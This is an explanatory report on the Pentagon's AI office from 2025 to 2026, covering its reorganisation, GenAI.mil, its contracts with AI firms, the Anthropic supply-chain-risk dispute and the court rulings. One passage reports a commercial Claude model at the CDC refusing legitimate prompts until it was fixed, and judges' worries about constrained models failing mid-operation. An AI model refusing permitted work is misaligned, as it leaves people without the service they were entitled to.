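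This is better evidence than a general argument about signals, because it concerns the same under secretary's office and a similar job. However, it rests on officials' opinions, and the effect of such an arrangement depends a good deal on who the under secretary is. Michael's authority was also growing at the time. Nextgov's *More AI tools coming in days or weeks, Pentagon R&D chief says* (2025) reported in December that the department had combined the Defense Innovation Unit, the CDAO and others under him. Vincent's *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (2026) cited a source who said that by October 2026 the unit's new head was to report directly to Hegseth.

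Andrew Mapes, who became the office's principal deputy after Palmieri, argued in May 2026 that the critics had been wrong. He said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent and freed the office to work faster. His most concrete example was a small one, that the CDAO no longer had to maintain its own business office. He also said that the move and the new prominence of applied AI sent "strong signals to the department" that the technology was a priority. Michael had by then cut the Pentagon's list of critical technology areas from 14 to six and kept AI on it. Mapes worked for Michael, so he was unlikely to criticise the arrangement in public.

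Some independent evidence supports him. The department launched GenAI.mil four months after the memo. According to Fortune (2026), Michael reported that 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and that the number had since grown sharply, although by June 2026 it was still less than half the workforce. The quality of their work with the tools was unproven. Plumb and Horowitz most feared that the move would stop the Pentagon from distributing commercial AI, and it clearly did not. But it's hard to give the reporting line much credit for this, because commercial models were improving quickly and Michael was pushing hard to distribute them. User numbers are also weak evidence about Shanahan's concern, which was the office's work with the combatant commands.

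### Matty's move to Golden Dome

Matty does not appear to have commented publicly on the memo. He had opened a June meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum of 16 defence institutions, and CDAO (2025) posted an account of it on 13 August, the day before Feinberg signed the memo. There is no sign of public remarks from Matty between then and December, while Michael spoke for the Pentagon on AI.

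On 17 December 2025 DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* reported that Matty was leaving to work on Golden Dome and the department had notified Congress that week. Mapes would run the office until it had a new chief. Golden Dome is the Trump administration's planned missile defence system for the United States, with sensors and interceptors in space and on the ground. *Douglas Matty Leaving CDAO Post to Focus on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2025) put its expected cost at $175 billion and its target date at 2028.

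Neither Matty nor the Pentagon has publicly explained the move. His years in air defence artillery made him a natural choice for Golden Dome, which was a higher priority for the White House than most Pentagon jobs. He had also lost much of his authority in August, and he left within days of the deadline for the Advana and Maven plan. Either set of facts, or both, could explain his departure. His title and work at Golden Dome are not public either.

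The week before, DefenseScoop had asked Michael about Matty's status, and he replied by talking about the office's staff. He said the CDAO once had excitement around it and some great engineers, but "because it wasn't moving to capability, a lot of the good talent left". He was now trying to rebuild, which was hard when private companies paid AI specialists so well. Vincent (2025), in *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale*, describes him setting aside "recruiting Tuesdays" for his team to email, call and interview candidates.

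Michael's explanation may be true of some people. In 2023 DefenseScoop obtained internal documents suggesting that some staff were deeply unhappy with how senior leaders ran the office, and engineers on Advana had reason to be frustrated by repeated delays to the platform's upgrades. But he left out the administration's own cuts. The Defense Digital Service staff blamed DOGE for their resignations, and the official who described the office as in crisis cited the workforce reductions as well as personal choice. Michael noted that he had not joined the Pentagon until 20 May, by which time many of the named leaders had left. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who suggested that several senior roles in the office were still vacant a year later, in November 2026, despite Michael's recruiting.

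## The agreements and the office after Matty, December 2025 to December 2026

### GenAI.mil and who paid for it

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, in Matty's last weeks as chief, with Google's Gemini as its first model. It gave staff a commercial chatbot on an unclassified government system. Matty's successor, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee on 14 May 2026 that it had over 1.2 million users, out of about three million people the department hopes to reach. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) added that 30,000 people had taken training, or about one user in forty. He did not define "user", so the total could include people who signed in only once.

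Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil by the end of August, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. One official told her that staff had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another, who paid for Anthropic's Claude at home, said they could do in 20 minutes with it what took four hours on government systems. This official complained that GenAI.mil couldn't build agents, work inside an email inbox or connect to other software.

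That is hard to reconcile with Stanley's testimony that the platform had already deployed over 60,000 agents. Stanley and the official probably meant different things by "agent". Stanley's examples were agents that search the US Code or give guidance on the law of armed conflict, which sound more like reference tools. The official wanted an agent that could act in other programs, which is much closer to the agentic workflows the office had promised when it signed the 2025 agreements.

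It is harder to establish how the Pentagon paid for all this. The 2025 agreement with OpenAI contributed little or nothing up to the spring of 2026. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, last modified on 31 March, shows that the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and the value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. OpenAI had agreed a month earlier to put its models on classified networks, so if the office was paying for that work, it was using another contract. The entry can't show who paid for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, because ChatGPT seems to have arrived there after March.

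Less is known about the other three agreements. An October 2025 version of HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* predates Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, so it can't show whether the office later paid the company more or ended the agreement. It is not established how much the office has paid Google and xAI since the first $2 million each received.

Entries like these can miss a lot. The military used Claude through Palantir and other partners, so payments for it could be recorded under those companies' contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, announced its own agreement with Anthropic in August 2025. Classified purchases may not appear at all, and access sold at a token price barely shows up in spending data, however many people use it. The details can also be wrong. The OpenAI entry puts the work in Las Vegas, while the Pentagon's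 announcement put most of it around Washington.

The prototypes may still have mattered more than the sums suggest. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that they became the basis of the AI tools now on the department's classified networks. He drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build tools for uses that included warfighting, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence, a much broader range than the health care and office work that OpenAI had emphasised in public. Most likely, the 2025 agreements paid for early engineering, and the Pentagon obtained wide access by other means.

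### The break with Anthropic

The dispute that pushed Anthropic out also began with GenAI.mil. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account and sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its public one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

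The limits were in force when Matty's office signed its agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, and the department did not then treat them as a security risk. That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic that it would have to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From 4 December Michael, the research and engineering chief, negotiated by email with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his AI strategy, dated 9 January 2026 and released three days later, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

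Amodei defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He thought a promise to stay within the law would not rule out mass surveillance, because AI had changed what the government could do with information about Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also worried that Claude might collect more about people than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the terms.

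Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by WFMD, said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier setting the limit. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials that they could get an exception only by calling the company in real time. If he described the offer correctly, it was a bad one, because a commander can't wait on a phone call to a contractor. But it did offer some flexibility, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

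Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

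On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 2 March Michael signed the memo that described Anthropic as an unacceptable security threat. The formal paperwork for the designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

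### OpenAI's terms for classified networks

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on the day of the break. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a social credit system. The first two are almost the same as Anthropic's. Yet the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused.

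The contract reconciles the two mostly by referring to existing rules. OpenAI's models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires a human to be in control. If no rule required human control, that clause would not prohibit anything. OpenAI responded to this kind of objection by saying that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. But the sentence on weapons gives no date for those rules, although the next sentence cites a 2023 directive on testing.

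OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the models. They run only in the cloud, and OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on equipment in the field. The company operates its own safety systems, including classifiers that check for prohibited uses, and staff with security clearances stay involved. Anthropic had nothing like this for Claude on military systems, so OpenAI has a fair case that its limits are easier to enforce. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published.

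The surveillance terms were the weaker part of the first version. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional language that prohibits deliberate tracking of US persons, including with personal data the government buys commercially. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The addition supports Amodei's argument that "lawful" did not settle the matter, because there would have been less reason to add it if the original wording had clearly covered purchased data.

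OpenAI's terms are also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during an operation. OpenAI keeps control of safety systems that it can update while the military is using its models, so it has more continuing influence than Anthropic had. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation and asked for its own terms to be available to every AI company.

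In May 2026 the department signed agreements for classified networks with a wider group of companies. OpenAI's is the only classified-network contract in the papers Biddle obtained, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the other contractors' equivalents. It is therefore hard to tell whether those companies got the same protections as OpenAI or accepted all lawful uses.

### Two courts, two answers

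Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war.

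Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition of an "adversary" in the law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin gave most weight to the government's behaviour. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and Michael had kept negotiating afterwards. In April the government was also discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

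The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, voting two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

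Lin had the more detailed evidence on the technical question. Anthropic gave uncontradicted evidence that it can't reach, change or switch off a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model first. But a model can also fail because its training makes it refuse a request, without anyone at the company intervening. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Katsas's concern makes more sense if he had such failures in mind. It would apply to other suppliers' models too, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

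Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from military contracts under the law the D.C. Circuit considered. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company. The status of the July 2025 prototype agreement is less certain. Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

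Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

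The Pentagon went ahead with removing Anthropic's products without waiting for the courts. On 5 March its chief information officer had given the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove them. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael, who had pushed for the change and so was not a neutral judge, said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

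Michael also told Vincent and other reporters that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. He was right about classified work. Matty's office had signed agreements with four suppliers the previous summer, but those agreements did not put the other three companies' models on the networks where Claude was already running. The Pentagon added alternatives there only after it had decided to remove Claude.

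### Stanley's office

Stanley took over early in 2026, with Mapes, who had been running the office, as his principal deputy. Hegseth's January 2026 directives confirmed Michael's position by putting the Pentagon's innovation bodies under him, whereas the August 2025 memo had moved only the CDAO. The AI strategy released the same month gave the office a clearer list of jobs than Matty had announced. The office was to run "pacesetting projects", short, focused efforts modelled on the early days of Maven, and by May it had launched seven. They included GenAI.mil, drone swarms, a simulation environment for testing tactics, and projects to share data between military and intelligence organisations.

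Stanley testified that since July 2025 the office had cut the time to award other transaction agreements from years to as little as 45 days. But Matty's office had probably made an award almost that quickly before July. OpenAI seems to have applied through the call for frontier AI that opened on 1 May 2025, and the office announced its award 46 days later.

Stanley spent more of his statement on the combatant commands. Shanahan had worried about the office's links with them after the August memo. Stanley described systems shared with European Command for supporting Ukraine and planning tools for Indo-Pacific Command. Maven, which had over 50,000 users, was supporting the campaign against Iran. Some of the European work went back several years, so he could not credit all of it to the new arrangement, but the move under Michael had clearly not cut the office off from operations.

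His claims about speed in that campaign warrant more caution. He said Maven and the War Data Platform, formerly Advana, had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had compressed targeting "from days into seconds". A page later, he said the time to coordinate targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He may have been describing different stages of the work, but he did not explain the difference. He also gave no figures for mistaken strikes.

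On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. In September Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language, including job titles. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but the order did not refer to any such advance, and it left existing AI law unchanged. Stanley called the new name "a clear signal" of the department's direction and said that programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue uninterrupted.

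The new website drew more complaints than the name. AI.mil became SI.mil, and by late November its leadership page listed only Stanley and Mapes, though earlier versions had named other officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was running Maven. The department had appointed Army Colonel Molly Solsbury to the job only in August, but an anonymous source said she no longer held it. Savan Kong, the department's first chief experience officer, accepted that new leaders reorganise, but said that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". A former military official argued that secrecy about a system so widely used in operations raises the risk of misuse.
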